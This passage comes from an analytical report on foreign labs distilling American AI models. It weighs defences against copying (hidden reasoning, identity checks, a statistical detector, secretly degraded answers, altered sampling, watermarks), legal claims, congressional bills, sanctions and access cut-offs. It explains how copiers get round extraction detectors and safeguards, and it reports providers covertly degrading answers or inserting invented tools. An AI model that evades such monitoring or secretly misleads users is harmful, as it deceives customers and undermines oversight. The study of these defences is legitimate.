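Only removing the reasoning steps made much difference. The student's mathematics score fell by more than half, to well below its level before distillation, and Jiang suggests that the student had learned to skip the steps. Its programming did not get worse, probably because a finished program already contains the method.

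The test probably exaggerates both the protection against copying and the harm to honest users. The teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, but deleting a model's working after it has finished should not change its final answer. The deletion step probably lost or garbled many correct answers, in which case the student was also training on garbled answers. Commercial services do something milder, hiding the trace but still returning a written solution with the main steps.

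Honest users still lose information when they see only a summary of a model's reasoning. If an engineer gets an implausible figure for the load on a beam, the full trace might show that the model misread the units, while a summary might leave that step out.

Hiding a model's reasoning also gives the least protection to programming and long tasks with tools, the skills that the reported campaigns mostly sought. The provider cannot hide the model's actions in such tasks, and in the web-task experiment the student did only somewhat worse without the teacher's reasoning.

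### Checking who the customers are

Anthropic responded to the campaigns with stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. The American agencies also want better identity checks. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the warning signs the agencies gave providers, such as an account that runs day and night, a new subscription that reaches maximum use almost immediately, and a single subscription with the traffic of a large company.

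These checks also burden honest people. A two-person start-up may have to send documents and wait for approval. A programmer who leaves an AI agent fixing bugs all weekend will trigger at least one of the warnings.

Usage limits do little against a copier with many accounts. The operators linked to Alibaba made about 26 exchanges per account per day, and a limit low enough to stop them would also stop most programmers. At that rate, 40 accounts could collect a thousand answers in a day, enough to train a small student model like those in the open experiments.

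### Looking for patterns across accounts

Copying is easier to detect in a large group of queries than in a single query. Anthropic has built programs that look for coordinated accounts and repeated attempts to extract a model's reasoning, but it has not published their error rates. Researchers have publicly tested a simpler detector.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two questions about tax returns end up close together. They then compare a batch of recent queries with a batch of past queries from ordinary customers, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

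$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{avg}\,k(x, x') + \text{avg}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\text{avg}\,k(x, y)$$

The x's are ordinary queries and the y's are recent ones. The function k is larger when two queries are closer in meaning, and each average runs over all pairs. If the two batches are alike, recent queries are as close to ordinary ones as ordinary ones are to each other, and the result is near zero. If the recent batch contains hundreds of versions of one request, those queries are much closer to each other than to ordinary traffic, and the result rises.

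The researchers compared batches of ordinary queries with each other and set the alarm threshold at the level that only 5% of those comparisons exceeded. The detector therefore needs no examples of copying.

The detector was tested on 14 pairings of ordinary queries with copying queries from four published copying methods, in batches of 1,500 queries. It raised a false alarm on 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught every batch in which copying queries made up a quarter or more of the total, 93.7% of batches in which they made up a tenth, and 59.0% in which they made up a twentieth, or 75 queries out of 1,500. In a smaller trial with copying queries at a twentieth of the total, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100.

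Most of the tests assumed a copier who was not trying to avoid this detector. In one test, the copier chose queries that blended in better. Detection at the one-twentieth share fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the student, which was learning to judge whether film reviews were positive, also fell from 76% to 67%. At higher shares the detector still caught everything. Liu and colleagues warn that a more determined copier might do better.

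The results probably overstate how well the detector works, because the two kinds of query often had different subjects. For example, some of the copying queries came from Wikipedia text, while the ordinary ones were film reviews or news stories. A company that wants to copy Claude's programming skill asks about programming, as do many of Claude's honest customers.

The detector also needs a clean sample of ordinary traffic, which a provider that has already been serving undetected copiers may not have. When 5% of the reference sample consisted of copying queries, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. Each alarm also covers a whole batch, so if the batch mixes many customers, someone still has to work out which of them caused it.

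A copier can also split its queries among several companies, so that each sees only a small part of the campaign. Anthropic shares technical signs of copying with other laboratories and cloud companies, and the agencies recommend that the whole industry do so. The shared data can include internet addresses, query volumes and timing, according to Help Net Security. If a company wrongly flags an honest customer, the customer's details could reach several other companies, and all of them might close the customer's accounts.

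### Altering answers without telling the customer

The agencies' September advisory recommends that providers secretly give suspected copiers worse answers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, considered this the most striking recommendation. Secrecy is useful because a copier who loses an account opens another, but one who doesn't know the answers are poor may keep buying them and training on them.

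The advisory's summary says providers should subtly alter responses to "suspected" attempts, but Hsiao says the measure applies to requests the provider is highly confident are malicious. Help Net Security reports two levels of response. When a provider suspects copying, it can vary its answers, limit how deeply the model reasons, reach the correct answer by different routes, make its style inconsistent, or quietly switch the customer to a weaker model. Once it has confirmed the copying, it can alter the answers themselves. The agencies add that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model, since these testers would otherwise be using something different from what other customers use.

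The standard of proof matters because copiers are rare among a provider's customers. Suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts are copying, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.3% of the others. If the provider secretly gave flagged accounts worse answers, it would affect 900 copiers and about 3,000 honest customers, who would make up more than three-quarters of the total. Unlike a customer who gets an error message, a hospital that doesn't know it is receiving a weaker model's answers can't complain. Secretly altering answers would also damage trust in the service more widely.

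Some of the recommended changes may not hurt the copier either. Jiang's rewordings resemble the agencies' suggestion to vary style and presentation, and the student model trained on the most heavily reworded answers did slightly better at mathematics than the one trained on the originals. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones made the student somewhat worse at conversation but hardly affected its mathematics or programming. This agrees with the earlier finding that students can learn from reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

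Jiang's copier also didn't check the model's answers before training on them, whereas a real one can run programs and verify mathematical answers first. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Jiang tested only one student, from the same family of models as its teacher, and thinks the defences might work better when the two are less alike.

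Switching a copier to a weaker model should do more, because the weaker model's answers don't contain the skill the copier wants. If the copier asks for 5,000 solutions to hard problems and the weaker model can solve only a fifth of them, the copier will get about 1,000 correct ones. A copier that checks answers will notice the drop and may move to another account, but it will still have lost some time.

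The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs so that an outsider learns less from them. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate for everyone who receives them.

At least one company has used false material in its own product. According to Libon and colleagues, source code leaked in March 2026 showed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, added invented tools to the instructions in some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

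### Changing how the model chooses its words

Other researchers have tried to make every customer's answers less useful for training, so that the provider doesn't have to identify copiers. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. In 2025 Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which shifts those choices towards the tokens that would most harm a model trained on them. The provider estimates the harm using a small model of its own in place of the copier's.

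Savani and colleagues tested the defence on school-level mathematics problems. It reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. Honest customers would therefore get much less accurate answers, and the protection proved fragile. Libon and colleagues repeated the test on the same 5,231 problems with the same models, a 7-billion-weight teacher distilled from R1 and a 3-billion-weight student from Meta's Llama family. They changed only what the copier could do.

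The original test assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the raw replies. A copier who did routine data cleaning, with no extra queries, regained much of the lost accuracy. One who also sent more queries regained almost all of it when the defence was at its milder settings. With one optional API feature, which some providers offer and others have withdrawn, the copier's model recovered almost fully at every setting that kept the provider's model at 70% accuracy or more.

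Limiting the number of queries would not solve this. The defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so honest customers also have to ask again, and a limit that stops the copier from repeating questions would stop them too. Libon and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a defence works state how many queries the copier can send, how many different questions it has, and which API features it can use. They think a defence that only appears to work may be worse than none, because the provider may stop looking for a better one.

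In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid harming ordinary users by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged and controlling only the random draws. The provider groups queries by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers used for that answer.

Suppose one copier has 50 accounts, and the first question from each is about the same kind of geometry problem. The model answers all 50 with the same random numbers and gives much the same solution, so the copier has paid 50 times for one example. A customer with a single account gets answers as varied as before, because each later question uses new random numbers.

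The researchers support this with a result about the gap between a student's performance on its training examples and on new ones. If the copier has K accounts that each send T queries, the upper limit on the gap normally shrinks in proportion to the first expression below. If every account receives identical answers, it shrinks only in proportion to the second:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

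With 100 accounts, the second limit is ten times the first, because the extra accounts add nothing. In practice, different questions get different answers, so the benefit depends on how many groups the copier's questions fall into.

The language experiments used a Qwen3.5 teacher with 397 billion weights and three smaller students. The teacher answered 10 rewordings of each question, and rewordings in the same group shared their random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in grouping them.

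| Test | Student | Before training (%) | After ordinary answers (%) | After answers under the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| School mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| Competition mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

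The defence removed between about a fifth and two-fifths of each student's gain, so every student still improved considerably. A second experiment, with image models and 50 accounts, measured how far the student's pictures differed from real photographs, where a lower score is better. The defence gave little protection when the accounts shared 70% of the randomness and the provider sorted 70% of the queries correctly, raising the student's score only from 8.5 to 9.2. When both figures were 90%, the score rose to 21.1.

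This test assumed a copier who wants one skill, spreads similar questions over many accounts and doesn't adapt. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method would work less well against a copier who collects answers on many subjects, and that a copier who worked out the grouping could weaken it. The method would also give less varied answers to honest academics who test a model through many accounts, so Diao and colleagues suggest separate access for them.

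Other customers would notice it too. If a thousand people each ask for a bakery name for the first time, many of them could get the same one. No single user's answers are worse, but the service becomes less useful as a source of different ideas.

### Marking the text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's writing that readers don't notice. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest before each token is chosen, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. If half of all tokens are favoured, about 500 of the 1,000 tokens in an ordinary text will be favoured by chance. A text of that length with 600 favoured tokens almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

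A watermark can also pass into a student model. A 2024 study cited by Diao and colleagues found traces of a watermark in models trained on watermarked text, even when that text was only a small part of the training data. Watermarks don't prevent copying, and most slightly change what the model writes. But they can provide evidence of copying, which was missing from the dispute over DeepSeek's R1. If o1's answers had carried a watermark, OpenAI could have published a statistical test on R1's outputs instead of relying on an unpublished comparison of style.

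Even a positive test would not show how the developer obtained the text, because a watermark could reach a model through ordinary web pages, as the name ChatGPT can. A watermark in the hidden reasoning traces would be better evidence, since few traces are posted online.

### Answers bought from other customers

Someone copying a model doesn't have to query it themselves. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that foreign actors have been buying logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. For example, someone with access to an accountancy firm's records might sell a year of its conversations with a model about tax returns. Transfer stations could be another source, because all their customers' questions and the model's replies pass through them.

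The provider has nothing suspicious to detect in this case. The accountancy firm is a real company that passes an identity check and sends ordinary queries at a normal rate. Altering answers would not help unless the provider altered them for everyone. A ban on customers from a particular country would not affect the buyer either, since the buyer was never a customer.

Some defences still work on purchased logs. The logs contain only what the customer saw, so they leave out any hidden reasoning, and a watermark remains in the text after the sale. The buyer also has less control over the content than someone who writes the questions. A developer whose model is weak at repairing database software may have to search through millions of conversations about recipes and holiday plans to find a few thousand that help. Logs from a business that uses the model for one kind of work would be much more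 valuable.

### Whether the defences stop copying

Providers combine several defences. OpenAI, for instance, uses model training, automated classifiers, API limits and investigations of coordinated groups. A combination should be stronger than any one part. For example, a copier who spreads queries over many accounts to avoid usage limits would still face shared random numbers. But none of these four studies measured defences working together, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

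If defences forced a copier to buy ten times as many answers, the lowest estimate of its bill would rise from $1.2 million for 16 million exchanges to $12 million, which a company that trains frontier models can probably afford. Delays would hurt it more. If finding working accounts and discarding altered answers took an extra two months after each release, that would add substantially to the copier's present lag of a few months.

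Small-scale copying is harder to prevent than large-scale copying. A developer that needs a thousand good solutions to improve a small model at one skill will almost certainly get them, since no published detector could find so few queries among a large provider's traffic. A developer that wants a frontier model's abilities in many fields needs far more answers and has to collect them again after each new release, which gives the provider many more chances to notice. The provider can also reduce what the developer learns each time by hiding the model's reasoning and serving weaker models.

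## What do the bans on distillation say, and can they be enforced?

American developers forbid distillation in the contracts their customers accept, and they can close the account of anyone who breaks them. Further enforcement is much harder because an American court has little power over a laboratory in Beijing. By early December 2026, no developer appeared to have sued a Chinese company over distillation, and the US government had threatened sanctions but had not announced any for distillation.

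### What the providers forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all bar business customers from using the answers they buy to train rival models. The table compares OpenAI's services agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* and Google's Gemini API terms with DeepSeek's terms.

| Provider | What customers may not do | Exceptions | Who owns the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | A "Permitted Exception" | The customer |
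| Anthropic | Use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Anthropic's approval | The customer |
| Google | Use the API to develop models that compete with it | None in the clause | Google claims no ownership |
| DeepSeek | No such ban since January 2025 | None needed | The customer |

An older version of OpenAI's contract, its *Business Terms* (2023), allowed customers to train models meant mainly to classify or organise data. For example, a shop could have ChatGPT label 50,000 emails as complaints, refund requests or questions, then train a small sorting model on the labels.

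It is often unclear whether a model competes with the provider's. A law firm that trains a small model on GPT's answers to review its own leases isn't selling anything, but it may stop paying OpenAI for that work. Anthropic's wording also covers products, and read literally it could stop a start-up from building a programming assistant on Claude, because Anthropic sells one too. Yet Anthropic supplies several companies that do this, and in practice the provider decides which breaches to act on.

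Some clauses apply before any training begins. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks", and its consumer terms forbid users from collecting answers with a program or getting around usage limits. A student who writes a script to save 10,000 replies has broken the consumer terms, whatever she does with the replies.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have become more permissive. When DeepSeek released R1, it changed its terms to let anyone distil from its API's answers. Alibaba's first Qwen licence, in 2023, forbade developers to use the models' output to improve other large language models, but its later licence for Qwen2.5-72B required only that they credit Qwen. These companies have less to protect, because they publish the weights of many of their models.

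### What a provider could sue for

Breach of contract is the most direct claim, but the provider can bring it only against someone who accepted the contract. A laboratory that buys through a transfer station, or buys another customer's saved conversations, may never have done so. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, Anthropic gives the customer its interest in the answers. The customer can therefore own an answer and still be bound by a promise not to train a rival model on it. Someone who later obtains the answer has not made that promise.

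A provider that won in an American court would still have to collect the damages, and Chinese courts have enforced American judgments only occasionally. They are more open to arbitration awards, because China and the United States have both joined the main treaty on enforcing them. The size of the loss would also be in dispute, since the copier paid for its answers and nobody knows how many sales the provider lost to the copy.

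Copyright law may weaken the contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X, the social network, against Bright Data, which had collected public posts in breach of X's terms. The judge reasoned that X was using its terms to try to control the copying of text that belonged to its users, which is a matter for copyright law. A distiller could make the same argument about answers whose rights the provider has assigned to customers. The provider would reply that its answers, unlike the posts, were never public.

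A copyright claim by the developer would probably fail. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that American copyright requires a human author, so a page that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright. If a customer contributed enough to qualify for copyright, the customer would own it. The developers are also in an awkward position, because they defend training on other people's books and articles as fair use, and Anthropic won a ruling in 2025 that training on books it had bought was lawful. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, called the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

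Trade secret law is more promising. It protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so it doesn't cover an ordinary answer that anyone can buy. But taking such answers in bulk may be different. In a 2020 case, a rival had collected millions of insurance quotes from Compulife's website. Although anyone could look up a single quote, a federal appeals court held that using a program to gather so many could be an improper way to obtain the database behind them. A provider could argue that 28.8 million exchanges reveal a model's skill in a similar way. Its case would be strongest for reasoning traces that it deliberately hides.

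The copier would answer that the same law permits reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it. The provider could point to the false accounts, since the law counts misrepresentation as an improper method. It is uncertain which argument would win.

This law can apply to conduct abroad if part of the theft took place in the United States. In 2020 a Chicago jury ordered Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, to pay Motorola Solutions about $765 million for stolen trade secrets and copied software. Courts later reduced the total, but in 2024 an appeals court allowed Motorola damages for sales outside the country as well. Hytera had a US radio business to protect. A laboratory that publishes its weights and earns its money in China has much less to lose from a US judgment.

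The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer system without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to see information doesn't break this law by putting it to a forbidden use. A paying customer who trains a rival model on the replies would therefore probably not break it, even though the contract forbids the training. Someone who returns under a false name after being banned is in a weaker position, because in 2016 an appeals court found a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop.

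Patents help least against distillation. Google has an American patent on training distilled models, with Hinton, Vinyals and Dean as its inventors, but it describes training on a teacher's soft targets, which an API customer doesn't see. American patents also generally don't cover a process carried out in China. A company can sometimes block imports made with its patented process, but a federal appeals court decided in 2003 that this rule applies only to physical goods, not information, which would probably exclude a file of weights.

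Most of these claims would also require evidence from the copier's files, and China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. A developer that sued might have to reveal how it detects copying and what it trained its own models on. These difficulties may explain why developers have published accusations and closed accounts instead of suing.

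Intermediaries are easier targets. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and resold the access. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and Microsoft later named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case was about bypassing safety filters, not distillation, but a provider could try the same approach against a transfer station that uses American web hosts or payment companies.

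### The Kratsios memo

The White House first set out a policy on 23 April 2026, in a memo signed by Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". He promised the administration would share information with American developers, help them coordinate against the campaigns and work with them on best practices. It would also "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable.

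According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release cheap products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks. He added that these companies can strip out safety protections and the mechanisms that keep a model neutral and truthful. The first argument is less alarming than the claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, because if the copies match only on selected benchmarks, American companies may lose sales but keep most of their technical lead.

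The memo created no offence or penalty and, as Defense One (2026) noted, named no companies. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

Competition law is also an obstacle to coordination, because it makes American developers, who compete with one another, cautious about exchanging information. A Just Security article by someone who works at the Law Reform Institute cites a Bloomberg report that developers were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. The article argues that a narrow exchange of security data would probably be lawful but that company lawyers will slow it down. The institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like the one they issued in 2014, which said that competition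 law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks.

### Bills in Congress

The main House bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, the last step recorded in The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It still needs votes in both chambers. The version on govinfo, the government's publishing service, describes distillation by the owners of closed models as a legitimate research method and distinguishes it from "model extraction attacks". The bill therefore doesn't target a company that distils its own large model into a small one.

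According to Just Security, the executive branch would have 180 days under the bill to identify the foreign companies behind extraction attacks and the networks that supply false accounts. It would publish a list of attackers and report to Congress 30 days later, with yearly updates for three years. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add the companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot buy certain American technology without a licence. The president could also choose to freeze their property in the United States. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

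The report could be the bill's most useful part. It would cover how the companies copied, who helped them and how much distillation contributed to their models. Writing in Just Security, a supporter of strong sanctions concedes that the public record on distillation "does not yet show how central it is" to any particular laboratory. Government findings on that question would give outsiders a better basis for judgment than the accusers' statements. They would be less useful if officials kept the supporting evidence secret, as the agencies did in September.

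The Senate has a similar bill, the BLADE Act, which govinfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) dates to 5 August. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it. Senator Bill Hagerty's office's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) presents unauthorised use of American models by foreign adversaries as both an economic and a security threat. PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act* describes a system run by the Commerce Department, with a confidential channel for developers, a public guide to defences within 210 days, and a list of attackers and account suppliers who could face export controls and sanctions.

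Supporters hoped to attach such measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated possible wording that included provisions from the BLADE Act. In early December, however, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) named three measures that congressional leaders had agreed to include, all concerning chips. Tim Scott, the Senate committee chairman who gave the last approval, is a sponsor of the BLADE Act. Negotiators may have included some of its wording separately, but the final text was not yet public.

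A smaller House bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology agree with the industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill went to the House science committee. A definition would help courts and honest customers, because people copying a model often send the same queries as ordinary users.

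### Threats of sanctions

In July 2026, the same month Kratsios accused Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that distil American models and put them on the Entity List. By early December the US government had not publicly listed any company for distillation.

On 23 November the Commerce Department did list an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, for another reason. It also listed the cloud company Megaspeed and five of Megaspeed's affiliates. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* reports that the department saw a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling chips. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to fight the decision. It has some reason for confidence, because Global Times' *Alibaba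 rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that in October an American judge blocked certain restrictions that the Pentagon had placed on Alibaba as an alleged supporter of the Chinese military.

Discretionary sanctions would give Washington bargaining power that mandatory ones would not, according to an article in Just Security. The president could offer to hold back if a Chinese laboratory closed its false accounts and made commitments that outsiders could check. But a threat works only while the laboratories believe it, and five months without a listing for distillation probably made Bessent's threat less convincing. Skeptics cite the long record of weak American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property, which the author accepts as a fair warning.

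Sanctions would also hurt American companies. A full freeze would affect payments, hosting and licences, and could leave firms unsure whether they may keep using Chinese models they have already downloaded. A House investigation found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on a Moonshot model. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two committee chairmen behind the investigation proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. Under this proposal, the Chinese laboratories would lose some customers but could continue to copy frontier models.

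Neither kind of measure stops a copied skill from spreading within China. If Moonshot publishes a model distilled from Claude, another laboratory can distil Moonshot's model without contacting Anthropic. Just Security cites research suggesting that gains made by a few laboratories spread this way, and sanctions on named companies can't easily prevent it.

### What Beijing has offered

China's officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and they threatened countermeasures after the agencies' advisory in September. But at the Chengdu talks in July they had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

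The Chengdu offer depends on what would count as proof. American companies may be reluctant to give their account records to a foreign government that could pass them to the accused. A laboratory that learned it had been caught through payment records, for example, could change how it pays. Chinese officials can therefore keep asking for evidence that the companies have good reason to withhold.

Lack of a suitable law is not the main obstacle to enforcement. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in effect since October 2025, forbids businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical protections to take data that another business lawfully holds. In 2025 a Beijing court ruled against the company behind a camera app for copying the structure and weights of a cartoon-effects model made by Douyin, a Chinese video platform. A Chinese developer that used false accounts on a Chinese rival's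 service could face a similar suit.

An American provider would have a harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a defendant might argue that Chinese law doesn't protect the models' answers. The companies would also be asking Chinese officials to punish laboratories whose success the government wants. Moonshot would probably dispute the facts too. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

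### The Shenzhen summit

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and announced nothing about distillation. Trump said they had discussed AI. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) adds that the Chinese account did not mention chip controls.

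An American rule limiting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions if the two sides could not settle the matter. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and sanctions for distillation would add another dispute before then. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Both governments may have raised distillation privately, but nothing public suggests that the Chengdu position had changed.

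### A ban that only one side enforces

Without Beijing's help, an American ban mostly affects companies with something to lose outside China. Alibaba sells cloud services abroad and fights American restrictions in American courts, so it would probably take a credible threat over distillation seriously, although the threats made before April 2026 did not prevent the campaign Anthropic attributes to it. Moonshot has fewer foreign customers to lose, but an analyst quoted by Lin says that it and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres. Losing those would be a serious punishment, but the chip rule already restricts them for a different purpose. This weakens the threat, because a laboratory that expects to lose its chips whether or not it copies has little reason to stop.

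The ban has more effect through the providers, who can refuse service without going to court or getting Beijing's permission. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that the providers' efforts against distillation would probably slow some laboratories' updates to existing models sooner than the chip rule would. He expects the limits on overseas computing to matter most for the large training runs behind new flagship models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If that happens, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the ban on distillation.

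The bans limit honest developers but not laboratories that copy models through false accounts. An American university that wants to publish an open model trained on Claude's answers has to consider whether it competes with Anthropic, and may give up the project or use a weaker teacher. The House investigators complained that the United States lacks open models that match Chinese ones on price and performance, and the ban probably widens that gap a little.

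Punishment also comes late. Investigators may need months to link accounts to a company, and by then the company may have trained a model and published its weights. A government could still fine the company or freeze its assets, but it could not recall every copy of the model.

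## What access have American companies and the government withdrawn, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut off Chinese users since 2024, and in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving its two newest models to any foreigner. Distillation was the main stated reason for only one of these withdrawals, OpenAI's suspension of users linked to Alibaba in June 2026. The government's order was about hacking. Copying reportedly continued after each withdrawal, mostly through false accounts and resellers, and many people who had copied nothing lost access.

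### OpenAI's block on Chinese traffic

OpenAI had never sold its models in mainland China, but many Chinese developers used its API. In June 2024 it emailed them to say it would block API traffic from places not on its list of supported countries, starting on 9 July. It gave no further reason. American export rules did not clearly require the block. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export.

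OpenAI may have imposed the block because it feared misuse, since a few weeks earlier it had reported closing accounts used by propaganda groups in China, Russia and elsewhere. It may also have feared copying, but it did not publicly accuse DeepSeek of it until six months later. It had little commercial reason for the block. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies immediately offered free use of their models to developers who switched. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, said its offering in China had not changed, so some Chinese businesses could still buy the models' answers legally.

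OpenAI later added distillation to its explanation. In July 2026 it told the Financial Times that it served some Chinese-owned companies, but only in countries where it could monitor use and guard against distillation, according to *Veliki propust SAD-a* in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports, but a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it doesn't serve. It won't sell, for example, to a Singapore software house that a Beijing company owns through a Hong Kong holding company. The Decoder listed ByteDance, Tencent and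 Alibaba among the groups that the rule could affect.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives misuse by a foreign state as the main reason for the restrictions. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever the company operates, and what it builds with Claude could end up serving the military. Anthropic then mentioned distillation in a single sentence, as something these companies "could also potentially" do to advance their own AI and compete with American firms. That sentence also states a commercial interest, although the restrictions lost Anthropic paying customers. The US government doesn't seem to have asked for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already calling for tougher technology sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for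 Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

By February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, distillation had become its main complaint. It also argued that a copied model would probably lack the original's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

OpenAI trained one student model on a teacher's exact reasoning and another on what ordinary users see, then compared them on programming and defensive security tasks. After further training, the first was ahead only when it could use the most computing tested, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The experiment gives modest support for hiding a model's reasoning, but it doesn't show how dangerous a student would become from ordinary answers, which it would still receive.

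### The government's order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

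The letter required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export" of the two models, according to the Bloomberg text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A deemed export happens when a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as sending it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

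Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to control chip sales to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), this letter was unprecedented in how many people it covered.

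### The reason for the order

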